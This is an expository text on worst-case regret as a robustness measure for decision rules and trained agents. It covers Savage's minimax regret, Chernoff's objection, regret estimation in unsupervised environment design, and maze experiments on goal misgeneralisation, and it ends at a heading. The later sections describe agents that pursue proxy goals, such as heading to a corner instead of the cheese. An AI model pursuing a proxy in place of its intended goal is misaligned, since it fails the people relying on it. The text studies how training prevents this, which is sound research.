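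One response is to divide each regret by a measure of its environment's scale. The most common choice is the ideal return, and another is the range between the returns of the best and worst policies. This range is 10 − 8 = 2 on a normal day, 8 − 2 = 6 during the roadworks and 2 − 1 = 1 in the shortage. The table lists each agent's normalised regrets for the three environments in the same order.

| Agent | Divided by the ideal return | Worst | Divided by the range | Worst |
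|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.2, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| C | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |

Dividing by the ideal return ties B and C, because losing one of two possible deliveries in the shortage now counts for more than losing two of ten on a normal day. Dividing by the range gives all three agents the worst possible score. With only two routes, the wrong one is always the worst policy available, and each agent takes it at least once. A's loss of 6 deliveries during the roadworks therefore scores the same as C's loss of 1 in the shortage.

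Rescaling can also change a ranking by averages. If the days are equally likely, regret divided by the range averages 1/3 for both A and C, although C makes 1.67 more deliveries an hour on average.

Dividing regret by the ideal return is equivalent to scoring an agent by the share of the ideal return it earns. Anunrojwong and colleagues use this share as a third criterion for their seller. The pricing rule with the best worst-case share reaches at least 93% of the optimum on regret, but may guarantee only 68% of the attainable minimum revenue. They also find a compromise rule that reaches at least 92% of the optimum on all three criteria at once. If the seller knows only upper and lower limits on what buyers would pay, however, the best compromise may reach no more than 58%.

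Regret can be divided by other quantities for other purposes. Agarwal and Zhang divide each distribution's regret by a number that is larger when the distribution differs more from the training data. The resulting model has a tighter guarantee on distributions close to the data and a looser one on those about which the data contain little information. In control engineering, large enough disturbances, such as gusts of wind, could make any controller's regret arbitrarily high, so a standard method divides regret by the total size of the disturbances.

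### Proportional regret and the loss of half the value

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, calls regret divided by the range "proportional regret":

proportional regret = (best return − agent's return) / (best return − worst return),

or 0 if all policies have the same return. It lies between 0 and 1. Turner's agent acts in a fixed environment, and its designers are unsure which reward function they ought to give it. Multiplying a reward function by ten doesn't change which policies are best, but it multiplies ordinary regret by ten. Dividing by the ideal return removes that problem but creates another, because the result changes when we add a constant to the reward. Proportional regret is unaffected by either change.

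Turner uses it to prove that an agent with no information about the true reward can't guarantee more than half of the attainable value. Suppose the set of possible rewards includes both a reward R and its opposite, −R. The best policy for one is the worst for the other, so a policy with proportional regret x under R has 1 − x under −R, and one of them must be at least 1/2. For example, suppose an agent can move between two rooms and only one gives a reward, but the agent never finds out which. If it alternates between them, then in the long run it gets half of the reward it could have gotten, and no other policy has a better worst case.

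This theorem varies the reward and keeps the environment the same, whereas an intervention, as Richens and Everitt define it, does the reverse. Similar arithmetic applies to interventions only if the set contains environments where opposite behaviour is best, such as the normal day and the roadworks. A courier that can't tell these two apart and takes the Bridge with probability p has a proportional regret of 1 − p on the normal day and p during the roadworks, so its worst-case regret is at least 1/2. The arithmetic doesn't apply to a normal day and a fuel shortage, because the Bridge is the better route in both.

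The limit no longer applies if the agent receives information, even late. Turner proves that if a supervisor gives the agent the ideal policy after t steps, and the agent can still return to its starting point within k more, its worst-case proportional regret is at most 1 − γ^(t+k). Here γ is the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99 and t + k = 10, the bound is about 0.1. The guarantee fails if the agent has already done something it can't undo.

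### An experiment with agents that plan for the worst

An agent that maximises its worst-case return may have lower worst-case regret than one that maximises an average. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested this on two bandit problems. Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory for agents whose models of the world may all be wrong. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every possibility and maximises its expected reward. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some possibilities without probabilities and then choose the action whose worst-case expected reward across them is highest.

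In the first problem, the left arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the right arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process picks new probabilities before each round, so past rewards don't help predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the right arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per round. Its regret is highest, at 0.3 per round, when the left arm's probability is 0.7 and the right arm's is 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compare it with a Bayesian agent that is certain the left arm is better. That agent's regret can reach 0.5 per round, when the left arm's probability is 0.3 and the right arm's is 0.8.

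The comparison depends on that Bayesian agent's odd starting belief. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that considered all the allowed probabilities equally likely would also pull the right arm. The infra-Bayesian agent also doesn't have the lowest possible worst-case regret. An agent that pulled the right arm with probability 5/8 would never have an expected regret above 0.19 per round, though it would guarantee a reward of only about 0.36.

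In the second problem, the agent must learn which of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and which with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the arm with the higher probability of reward occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky and plans for the worse case. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that is either right or badly wrong. The table gives the median and 95th percentile of regret at the end of a run. "Greedy" means that the agent always takes the action that looks best.

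| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95% of runs at or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, believes 99% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, believes 1% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, believes 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The figures fit runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of a trap adds 9.6 to the expected regret and each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4. The typical infra-Bayesian agent would then have pulled the trap once in a risky world and the worse arm 99 times in a safe one. If we score each agent by the higher of its two median regrets, the infra-Bayesian agent gets 39.6 and the Bayesian agent that believes 1% of worlds are risky gets 609.6. But if we knew that nearly all worlds were safe, we would prefer the Bayesian agent by a wide margin.

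The experiment shows that planning for the worst case protects an agent against a bad estimate of the risk, but not that it beats a Bayesian agent with a good estimate, which did equally well in the mostly risky worlds.

Aryal and colleagues measure regret in the trap problem against the best policy for the true world, much as we did for the couriers. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), a related theoretical paper, instead compares an agent's reward with the highest expected reward that any action can guarantee across the possibilities. For the three couriers, that guarantee is 2 deliveries an hour, from the Bridge. Agent A would then have no regret even during the roadworks, because it still makes 2 deliveries an hour.

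### When one freak environment decides the score

Agent A would still score 6 even if roadworks happened only once in a century. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) notes that a few scenarios usually determine the result of a worst-case analysis, whether it uses regrets or costs. An environment that is equally bad for every agent doesn't raise worst-case regret, but a rare one in which a particular choice turns out very badly can.

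One reply is to restrict the intervention set to reasonably likely changes. Hajar, Kargin and Hassibi (2023), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret-Optimal Control under Partial Observability*, show that this choice can change how controllers rank. They simulated controllers for a Boeing 747 in wind and allowed the wind's distribution to differ from a forecast by at most a distance r. A standard controller designed for the forecast had a worst-case regret of a little over 5 at r = 0, which tied for the lowest of the four controllers tested, but at r = 4 it had the highest, 156. A controller designed to limit regret under any wind had the highest regret at r = 0, 13.8, and the second lowest at r = 4, 144. A controller that Hajar and colleagues redesigned for each value of r did best throughout, so its success depended on choosing the right r in advance.

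Another reply is to report the regret in every environment. The profiles of the three couriers are (0, 6, 0) for A, (2, 0, 1) for B and (0, 0, 1) for C. C's regret is never higher than B's and is lower on normal days, so we can prefer C to B without deciding how likely each kind of day is. The profiles also show that the choice between A and C depends on how frequent and important the roadworks are compared with the shortage. With hundreds of environments, a full list is hard to read, so a few summary figures have to replace it. *How robust is a robust policy?* applies five measures of robustness to policies for the European energy system and recommends that analysts use more than one, because each emphasises a different aspect of performance. It finds reporting the average and the spread separately especially useful.

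A third option is the conditional value-at-risk of regret, which is the average regret over a chosen share of outcomes, those with the highest regret. *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (2024) uses it as a target for decisions. If the share is 100%, the measure equals average regret, and as the share shrinks it approaches worst-case regret. With 90% normal days, 9% shortages and 1% roadworks, the couriers score as follows.

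| Share of days counted | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.06 | 1.89 | 0.09 |
| Worst 10% | 0.6 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Worst 5% | 1.2 | 2 | 1 |
| Worst 1% | 6 | 2 | 1 |

A's worst days are those with roadworks, and C's are those with shortages. A is the best courier if we average over each agent's worst 10% of days, and C is the best if we average over the worst 5%. The rare roadworks still affect A's score, but they determine the ranking on their own only if we look at just the most extreme days. These averages again require probabilities. *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* allows for errors in them by taking the highest such average over all distributions close to an estimated one, which brings back a worst case, but over a much smaller set.

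## How options that no agent takes can change the ranking

Regret compares an agent's result with the best possible result, so an agent's score depends partly on options it never takes. Adding an option can reverse the ranking of two agents even though both behave and earn exactly as before. This is decision theorists' main objection to worst-case regret, and it is almost as old as the idea.

### Savage's rule

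Worst-case regret began as part of a decision rule called minimax regret. A person who can't assign probabilities to the possible states of the world works out the worst-case regret of each option and picks the option with the lowest. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, credit the rule to the economist Jürg Niehans and to Savage, who proposed it around 1950.

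Savage wanted a less pessimistic alternative to maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the highest worst-case return. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) gives the example of a ladder that may be defective. Its owner can buy a new one and lose 1 unit of utility, or use the old one and gain 1 if it is sound but lose 10 if it is not. Buying guarantees −1, and nobody can do better than that if the old ladder is defective. A person who follows maximin therefore buys a new ladder even after a test indicates that the old one is sound, because relying on any test that sometimes errs makes the worst case slightly worse than −1.

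Suppose the test is right 95% of the time. Relying on it gives an expected return of −1.45 if the ladder is defective, but its worst-case regret is only 0.45. Always buying has a worst-case regret of 2, from throwing away a sound ladder, so someone who follows Savage's rule uses the test.

### A ferry that no courier takes

Suppose the courier's city opens a Ferry that runs only during fuel shortages. A courier who takes it then makes 9 deliveries an hour, and one who waits for it on any other day makes none. Agents A, B and C keep their old policies and never take the Ferry, so their returns stay the same, but their regrets change.

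| Agent | Normal day | Roadworks | Shortage, without and with the Ferry | Worst-case regret without the Ferry | Worst-case regret with the Ferry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always the Bridge) | 0 | 6 | 0, then 7 | 6 | 7 |
| B (always the Tunnel) | 2 | 0 | 1, then 8 | 2 | 8 |
| C (Bridge on normal days, Tunnel otherwise) | 0 | 0 | 1, then 8 | 1 | 8 |

A moves from last place to first because the ideal return in the shortage rises from 2 to 9, which adds 7 to every agent's regret on that day. The shortage is now the worst day for all three agents, whereas A's worst day used to be the roadworks. A's advantage of one delivery in the shortage therefore decides the ranking, and its disadvantage of six during the roadworks no longer affects it. B and C tie, even though C never earns less than B and earns 2 more on normal days.

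New options can change the ranking only if they raise the ideal return by enough. If they raise it by at most h in every environment, no agent's worst-case regret rises by more than h, so two agents can change places only if their worst-case regrets differ by less than h. For A to overtake B, the Ferry has to bring more than 7 deliveries an hour.

The Ferry does not change the ranking by worst-case return or the ranking by average regret. The ranking by average regret always matches the ranking by average return.

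### Chernoff's objection

The independence of irrelevant alternatives is the principle that someone who would not choose an option from a small set should not choose it when more options are added. Savage's rule can violate this principle. An employer who follows the rule and has to hire A or B will hire B. If a third courier applies who always waits for the Ferry, the worst-case regrets are 7 for A, 8 for B and 10 for the newcomer, so the employer hires A instead of B, even though the newcomer ranks last.

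The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and called it very serious. *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (Manski, 2008) quotes the passage, in which removing one of four strategies changes the choice among the other three. Savage agreed that this would be absurd in a rule for finding the best option. His example was a customer telling a butcher that he will have a duck instead of a chicken because there are geese for sale. Savage also showed that the difficulty remains when the chooser may randomise.

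*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) contains a result that helps explain the reversal. Under suitable conditions, a policy with the lowest worst-case regret is also the best on average for some probability distribution over the states of the world. That distribution depends on which policies are available and doesn't represent anyone's beliefs.

Without the Ferry, the uninformed courier minimizes worst-case regret by taking the Bridge a quarter of the time. This policy would be optimal if three-quarters of days were normal, a quarter brought roadworks and none brought a shortage. With the Ferry available, the courier minimizes worst-case regret by taking the Bridge on 25% of days, the Tunnel on 36% and the Ferry on 39%. This new policy would be optimal if half of days brought a shortage. The courier therefore acts as if shortages had become common, even though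 the opening of a ferry is no evidence that they have.

### Which axioms separate the rules

One way to judge a decision rule is to list conditions a good rule should meet and see which it breaks. The mathematician John Milnor did this for several rules in *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951). Chernoff was another early source of such conditions. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), the economist Leonid Hurwicz took his axioms from one of Chernoff's discussion papers.

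Milnor's basic conditions require a ranking to be complete and consistent, to ignore how environments are labelled, and to place an option above any other that it beats in every environment. Three further conditions distinguish between worst-case return, worst-case regret and the average that treats all environments as equally likely.

| Change that should not affect the ranking | Worst-case return | Equal-probability average | Worst-case regret |
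|---|---|---|---|
| Adding another option | Meets it | Meets it | Breaks it |
| Adding a constant to all returns in one environment | Breaks it | Meets it | Meets it |
| Listing one environment more than once | Meets it | Breaks it | Meets it |

The ferry illustrates the first row, and the bonus that the city paid during the shortage illustrates the second. For the third, suppose we list the fuel shortage as five environments, one for each working day. The equal-probability average then falls from 4.67 to 3.14 for A and from 5.67 to 3 for B, so A overtakes B because of how we wrote the list.

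No rule can meet all these conditions, because only the equal-probability average meets both the basic ones and the first two in the table. Suppose one option returns 10 and 2 in two environments, and another returns 8 and 4. Subtracting 8 from both returns in the first environment and 2 from both in the second leaves (2, 0) and (0, 2). These are mirror images, so a rule that favours neither environment must rank the options equally. By the same argument, any two options with equal totals must tie, and if adding options can't break the tie, only totals matter. Worst-case regret also ties the two options in the example when they are the only ones available. But adding a third option that returns 0 and 12 changes their regrets to (0, 10) and (2, 8), so the second option ranks higher.

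Worst-case regret does meet a weaker version of the condition it breaks. Adding an option that is never strictly the best in any environment doesn't change the ranking, because the ideal returns stay the same. If the Ferry had brought only 2 deliveries in the shortage, adding it would not have changed the ranking.

Later work lets the decision-maker consider a set of probability distributions and compares options by their highest average regret over that set. Halpern and Leung point out that this gives Savage's rule if the set contains every distribution, and expected utility if it contains only one. Hayashi's *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (2008) and Stoye's *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011) give axioms for such rules. Stoye uses violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives to identify ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that a single probability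 distribution doesn't capture. With a single distribution, adding the Ferry would not change how the other options rank.

In this later work, a condition called independence separates maximin from expected utility. Independence requires that mixing two options with a third in the same proportions leave their order unchanged. Suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether a courier follows its own policy or has to take the Ferry. A's expected returns on the three days become 5, 1 and 5.5, and B's become 4, 4 and 5. The worst-case return falls from 2 to 1 for A and rises from 1 to 4 for B, which reverses their order and violates independence. Worst-case regret satisfies the condition as long as the same coin toss applies to every available option, including the ideal one. This halves every regret, so the worst-case regrets become 3.5 for A and 4 for B, and the order stays the same.

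Expected utility satisfies both independence and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it requires probabilities. Savage drew a similar conclusion. He observed that maximin at least produces a consistent ordering, but it violates his "sure-thing principle", under which the environments where two options do equally well should not affect the choice between them. A person whose choices are consistently ordered and satisfy this principle is in effect already using probabilities.

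### Does the Ferry matter?

A defender of worst-case regret can answer that the Ferry is relevant because it shows what a courier could have earned. All three agents forgo at least 7 deliveries an hour in the shortage, and a measure of avoidable loss should reflect this. Manski defends Savage's rule on related grounds, arguing that someone making a decision wants to do well in that decision and has no reason to care what they would have chosen from a different set of options. He adds that Chernoff relied on intuition and never argued that the rule leads to worse outcomes.

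If this answer is right, the score doesn't compare the agents with one another. An employer who replaces A with B loses 2 deliveries an hour on a normal day and 1 in the shortage, and gains 6 during the roadworks. These differences are the same with or without the Ferry. If the employer is choosing between A and B, and neither will ever take the Ferry, its opening is no new reason to prefer A.

One can also deny that a measure of performance has to obey the axioms of a choice rule. A regret of 7 can accurately describe A, whatever it implies about whom to hire. Savage himself said that nobody claimed his rule picks the best option. He considered it a rule of thumb, most acceptable when the lowest attainable worst-case regret is small, because a person who follows it is then sure to lose little. In a preface dated 1971, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

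On this view, a lower score is not in itself a reason to prefer an agent. Anyone who uses the scores to decide which agent to deploy is using a choice rule, so Chernoff's objection applies again. Taken alone, a low score still means that the agent could have gained little from the other options in the comparison.

The most practical solution is to fix the list of allowed comparators before testing begins. If the ideal return is the best result among the agents tested, each new entrant can reorder the others, as the courier who waits for the Ferry did. With a fixed list, adding or removing an agent does not change any other agent's score. But two testers with different lists can still disagree. A tester who lists only the Bridge and the Tunnel ranks C first, while one who also lists the Ferry ranks A first. A fixed list can also go out of date. Against the shorter list, a courier who took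 the Ferry in the shortage would have a regret of −7.

### Comparing agents two at a time

Another way to stop the Ferry from affecting the ranking is to compare agents in pairs and measure each one's regret against the better of the two. Between A and B, A's worst-case regret is then 6 and B's is 2, so B wins whatever other routes exist. C beats both A and B, so these three agents still have a clear order. In general, though, pairwise comparisons can form a cycle, as they do for three other agents with the following returns.

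| Agent | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Y | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Z | 5 | 4 | 6 |

X falls short of Y by 1 in the second and third environments, and Y falls short of X by 2 in the first, so X has the lower worst-case regret and wins. Y beats Z by the same margin, and Z beats X. If we compare two agents first and then compare the winner with the third, the third agent always wins. If we compare all three together, the ideal return is 6 in every environment, and they tie with a worst-case regret of 2.

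A cycle requires at least three environments. With only two, an agent wins a pairwise comparison exactly when the sum of its two returns is higher, and a ranking by sums can't contain a cycle.

Philosophers and economists often warn that cyclic preferences can be exploited. An employer who has X might pay a small fee to replace it with Z, another to replace Z with Y, and a third to get X back. Manski replies that this happens only to someone who treats each exchange as isolated, forgetting the earlier ones and not expecting more. That may be a fair defence of someone who chooses once between two agents, but it doesn't help someone who needs to rank many, because no agent in a cycle comes first. Pairwise regret avoids Chernoff's objection but sometimes gives no ranking at all.

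## Estimating and reducing worst-case regret in trained agents

We could calculate the couriers' regrets exactly because the city has a handful of routes and three kinds of day. A program that has learned to find its way through mazes is harder to score. A grid of 13 by 13 squares allows more than 10⁵⁰ arrangements of walls, so nobody can test them all, and in most tasks nobody knows the ideal return in any one environment either. A tester has to run the agent in a sample of environments and calculate

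estimated worst-case regret = max over tested σ of [best return found(σ) − measured return(π, σ)].

To measure worst-case regret, a tester has to estimate the ideal return in each environment and find the environment where the agent's regret is highest. Underestimating the ideal return or missing the worst environment makes the agent look better than it is. For example, if a tester has only seen couriers take the Bridge during roadworks, the best return they know of for that day is 2 instead of 8, so Agent A seems to have no regret. A tester who leaves out the roadworks altogether also gives A a score of 0, although its true worst-case regret is 6.

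Most work on these estimates comes from unsupervised environment design, a way of training agents. A program called the adversary keeps choosing environments, or "levels", in which the agent's estimated regret is high, and the agent trains on them. If the estimates are good, this lowers the agent's worst-case regret.

### A second agent in place of the ideal policy

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced this approach with a method called PAIRED. It trains the adversary together with two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, in repeated rounds:

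1. The adversary builds a level, for instance by placing the walls, the goal and the starting point of a maze.
2. Both agents attempt the level several times.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

An impossible maze gives the adversary no reward, because both agents fail. If agents get more reward for solving a maze faster, the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, so the mazes become harder as the protagonist improves.

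Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has the lowest possible worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the antagonist and the adversary couldn't gain even by changing their policies together, though training may never reach one. They also prove that a policy that minimises worst-case regret succeeds in every solvable level, as long as some policy can do so and the rewards for success and failure are clearly different. For example, if the reward is between 0.8 and 1 for success and between 0 and 0.1 for failure, a policy that succeeds in every solvable level has a worst-case regret of at most 0.2, while one that always fails in some solvable level has a worst-case regret of at least 0.7.

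In two hard, human-designed mazes, PAIRED agents solved 40% and 18% of trials. Agents that faced an adversary trained only to lower their return solved 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither maze.

PAIRED's estimate of regret is weak because the antagonist is still learning. If neither agent can solve a maze yet, the estimated regret is zero, even if a short path leads to the goal. The adversary can also exploit accidental differences between the two agents. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, found that in a car-racing game PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports training changes that brought PAIRED's performance close to that of the methods that had outperformed it.

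Training a separate policy on each level until it stops improving gives a more direct estimate. A method called FARR does this, but *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it takes a lot of computation for tasks that are slow to learn.

### Replaying and editing levels

Prioritised level replay generates levels at random instead of training an adversary to build them. It estimates the agent's regret on each level and stores those with the highest estimates for the agent to practise on again. Jiang and colleagues proposed a version in which the agent learns only from the stored levels and uses new random ones only to estimate regret.

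Excluding random levels from training gives the agent less data but removes a bias. If a share q of the training levels are random, an agent at equilibrium may give up some robustness to do better on typical levels. Jiang and colleagues prove that its worst-case regret then exceeds the minimum by at most 2q times the range of possible returns. The agent therefore reaches the minimum when q is zero, but when q is one-half, the bound equals the whole range and so guarantees nothing.

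Replay can only reuse levels that the random generator has already produced. ACCEL, which Parker-Holder and colleagues introduced in 2022, also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps the edited versions if the agent's estimated regret on them is high.

Both methods need an estimate of regret that is cheap enough to calculate for thousands of levels. Two common ones use a value function, which is a program trained alongside the agent to predict its return from the current state:

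- Positive value loss measures how much better the agent does than predicted, averaged over the steps of a run. Steps where it does worse count as zero.
- Maximum Monte Carlo takes the highest return the agent has ever had on the level and subtracts the predicted return, again averaged over the steps.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a variant of the second estimate, which subtracts the agent's current average return instead of a prediction. If the agent has never done well on a level, this estimate is too low. It can also be too high in a level with random rewards, because one lucky run can earn more than the ideal policy earns on average.

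Sometimes an exact solver can calculate the ideal return, which then replaces the highest return seen so far, but few real tasks allow this. If a mouse earns 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by γ, the ideal return is γ^(d−1), where d is the length of the shortest path. With γ = 0.999 and a path of 20 steps, that is about 0.98. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also wrote a solver for a harder task, in which it checks 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and treasure chests.

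### Estimates that don't track regret

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked the two common estimates in a simulation of a robot that navigates by laser scanner. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the agent's success rate, although regret falls as success rises. Positive value loss was so noisy that it was often high on levels the agent had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function causes these problems, because a robot that sees little of its surroundings can't predict its return well. If the predictions are about the same on every level, maximum Monte Carlo is high on any level the agent has ever solved.

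Their remedy is to choose levels by "learnability", defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. They test the agent on 5,000 random levels, keep the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and draw half of the training levels from these. The table compares learnability with regret on levels that a perfect agent would always solve, when success earns 1 and failure 0. The third column assumes that the agent has had enough attempts to succeed at least once if it can.

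| Success rate | True regret | Highest return seen minus average | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Learnability is zero on levels the agent always fails. This makes it useful for choosing what to practise, because an agent learns little from those levels, but it can't be used to measure worst-case regret, because the levels with the highest regret are among them.

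Rutherford and colleagues sampled 10,000 solvable levels and ran each agent ten times on every one. They then reran the agent on the levels where it did worst and reported the new success rate, because the lowest scores in the first run are partly due to bad luck. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every level would still fail at least half of its ten attempts on about 16 of the 10,000. Since every level is solvable, one minus the reported success rate is roughly the agent's average regret on its worst levels, which is the conditional value-at-risk of regret described earlier.

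By this test, agents trained for learnability did better than those trained with replay or ACCEL, although all methods had similar success rates over the whole sample. In the robot simulation, another method did as well as training for learnability. It ranked only solvable levels, using 1 − p, which is very close to true regret on those levels. The same method performed badly when unsolvable levels were included, because 1 − p is highest on them. The older methods' poor results therefore seem to come from how they estimate regret rather than from using regret as a target.

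### Newer estimates

Several papers from 2026 still use substitutes for exact regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability because computing exact regret would require the optimal policy. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues propose a better estimate of regret in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026). They work with mazes in which a locked door sometimes blocks the only path to the goal. Few random mazes require the key, but those that do are much harder.

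Their estimate looks for moments when the agent was in a better position than at the start. Let V(s) be the return that the agent's current policy would earn from state s. If nothing in the level is random, and we ignore the discount for delay, then

regret ≥ maxₜ [ rewards before step t + V(sₜ) ] − V(s₀).

This holds because another policy could repeat the agent's moves up to step t and then continue as the agent usually does from there. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of solving a maze from the start. In one run it reaches a spot from which it would succeed 80% of the time, but then fails. Its regret is at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and we can tell this even though the run earned no reward.

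In practice the agent has to learn V, and if its V is too high, so is the estimate, even on impossible levels. Mead and colleagues therefore set the estimate to zero on any level that the agent has never solved. This excludes impossible mazes from training, but also solvable ones on which the agent always fails. The final estimate averages similar quantities over a run, so it ranks levels for training but isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound on regret.

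Replay did better with this estimate than with either older one, and the older ones did extremely badly on the mazes with keys. Choosing levels by learnability also did poorly there. Mead and colleagues had still better results with a trained adversary that builds each part of a maze only when the agent is about to see it, so the adversary can receive a reward for each part, not just one for the whole maze. Its advantage grew when the mazes were 17 or 21 squares wide instead of 13, but training took about four times as long as with replay or ACCEL. These comparisons use average success on a few hand-designed mazes, so they don't measure worst-case regret directly.

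### Proxy goals and rare levels

Estimating regret matters most when an agent's worst failures are rare in training. Suppose a mouse learns in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. "Go to the corner" is then a proxy goal, which produces the right behaviour in almost every training level but not in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else. If the mouse later runs skilfully to an empty corner and ignores the cheese, researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

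Abdel Sadek and colleagues divide levels into two kinds. In an ordinary level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. In the other kind, which we can call a revealing level, some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the ideal return for the true goal. Revealing levels make up a share α of training levels and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets after training.

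Their first theorem concerns agents trained for a high average return. It assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α is no greater than ε, one such policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly after training and falls more than βC short of the ideal average return for the true goal. In the proof, this policy follows the proxy goal in every level. It loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in each revealing level, so its average loss in training is at most α.

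The second theorem concerns agents trained for low worst-case regret. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average return after training is within ε of the best possible, for any α and β. The policy can see which level it is in, so the minimum is zero. Its regret is therefore at most ε in every level and, as we saw earlier, over any mixture of levels.

For example, suppose ε is 0.01 and 1% of the training levels are revealing. A mouse that ignores the cheese in all of those levels can still be within 0.01 of the best average return. If its worst-case regret must be within 0.01 of the minimum, it can lose at most 0.01 in any single maze. It may still prefer the corner when the detour reduces its return by less than that, so the theorem doesn't rule out all pursuit of the proxy goal.

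The first theorem shows only that a bad policy can pass a test based on average return, not that training will find such a policy. The second assumes that the adversary can always find the worst level. If it finds only levels whose regret is within η of the highest, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η. Both theorems also assume that the reward is correct in revealing levels, but designers may not have thought about those levels.

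As a corollary, low worst-case regret is necessary as well as sufficient for protecting against every change in how often each level comes up. Any training method that provides this protection must therefore produce a policy with low worst-case regret, even if the method never calculates regret.

Maximising worst-case return gives no such protection. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy can have the highest possible worst-case return even if its return in every other level only matches the best return achievable in the hardest level. If the cheese is unreachable in even one maze, a policy that never looks for cheese can therefore maximise worst-case return.

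### The maze experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these predictions in three kinds of maze, each 13 by 13 squares.

| Task | True goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Revealing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
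| Keys and Chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys as well | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests |

The share of revealing levels in the training distribution ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Some agents trained on random levels from this distribution. Others trained with the robust version of replay or with ACCEL, each using either the exact solver or the highest return seen so far to estimate regret. Each trained agent was then tested on 256 levels from the revealing distribution.

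Agents trained on random levels pursued the proxy goal unless enough of those levels were revealing. Around 10% had to be revealing in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, while 1% was enough in Cheese on a Dish. The same agents did well in ordinary levels and reached the corner or the dish efficiently in revealing ones, so a general lack of skill did not cause the failures.

In Cheese in the Corner, every method based on regret produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of levels were revealing, and some still did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the exact solver was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. Replay with the highest return seen so far was generally the least robust. The adversaries helped by choosing revealing levels far more often than chance, which gave the agents much more practice in them.

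A method that only stores and replays levels can't do this if no revealing level ever appears. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never turned an ordinary level into a revealing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese freely, ACCEL produced robust agents even from a training distribution with no revealing levels.

They also checked whether longer training would solve the problem. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained on random levels, 0.1% of which were revealing, gradually stopped chasing the dish after 200 million steps. At lower shares, agents trained for 1.5 billion steps were still less robust than agents trained with most of the regret-based methods for 200 million.

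Results in this task also depended on how the agent's input represented the maze. In the main experiments, six layers of the input showed the dish and only one showed the cheese, which made the dish easier to learn about. With a single layer for each, all methods were fairly robust, including training on random levels. An agent can adopt a proxy goal when the levels that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare, but whether it does also depends on which goal is easier to learn.

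### How a biased estimate misled the adversary

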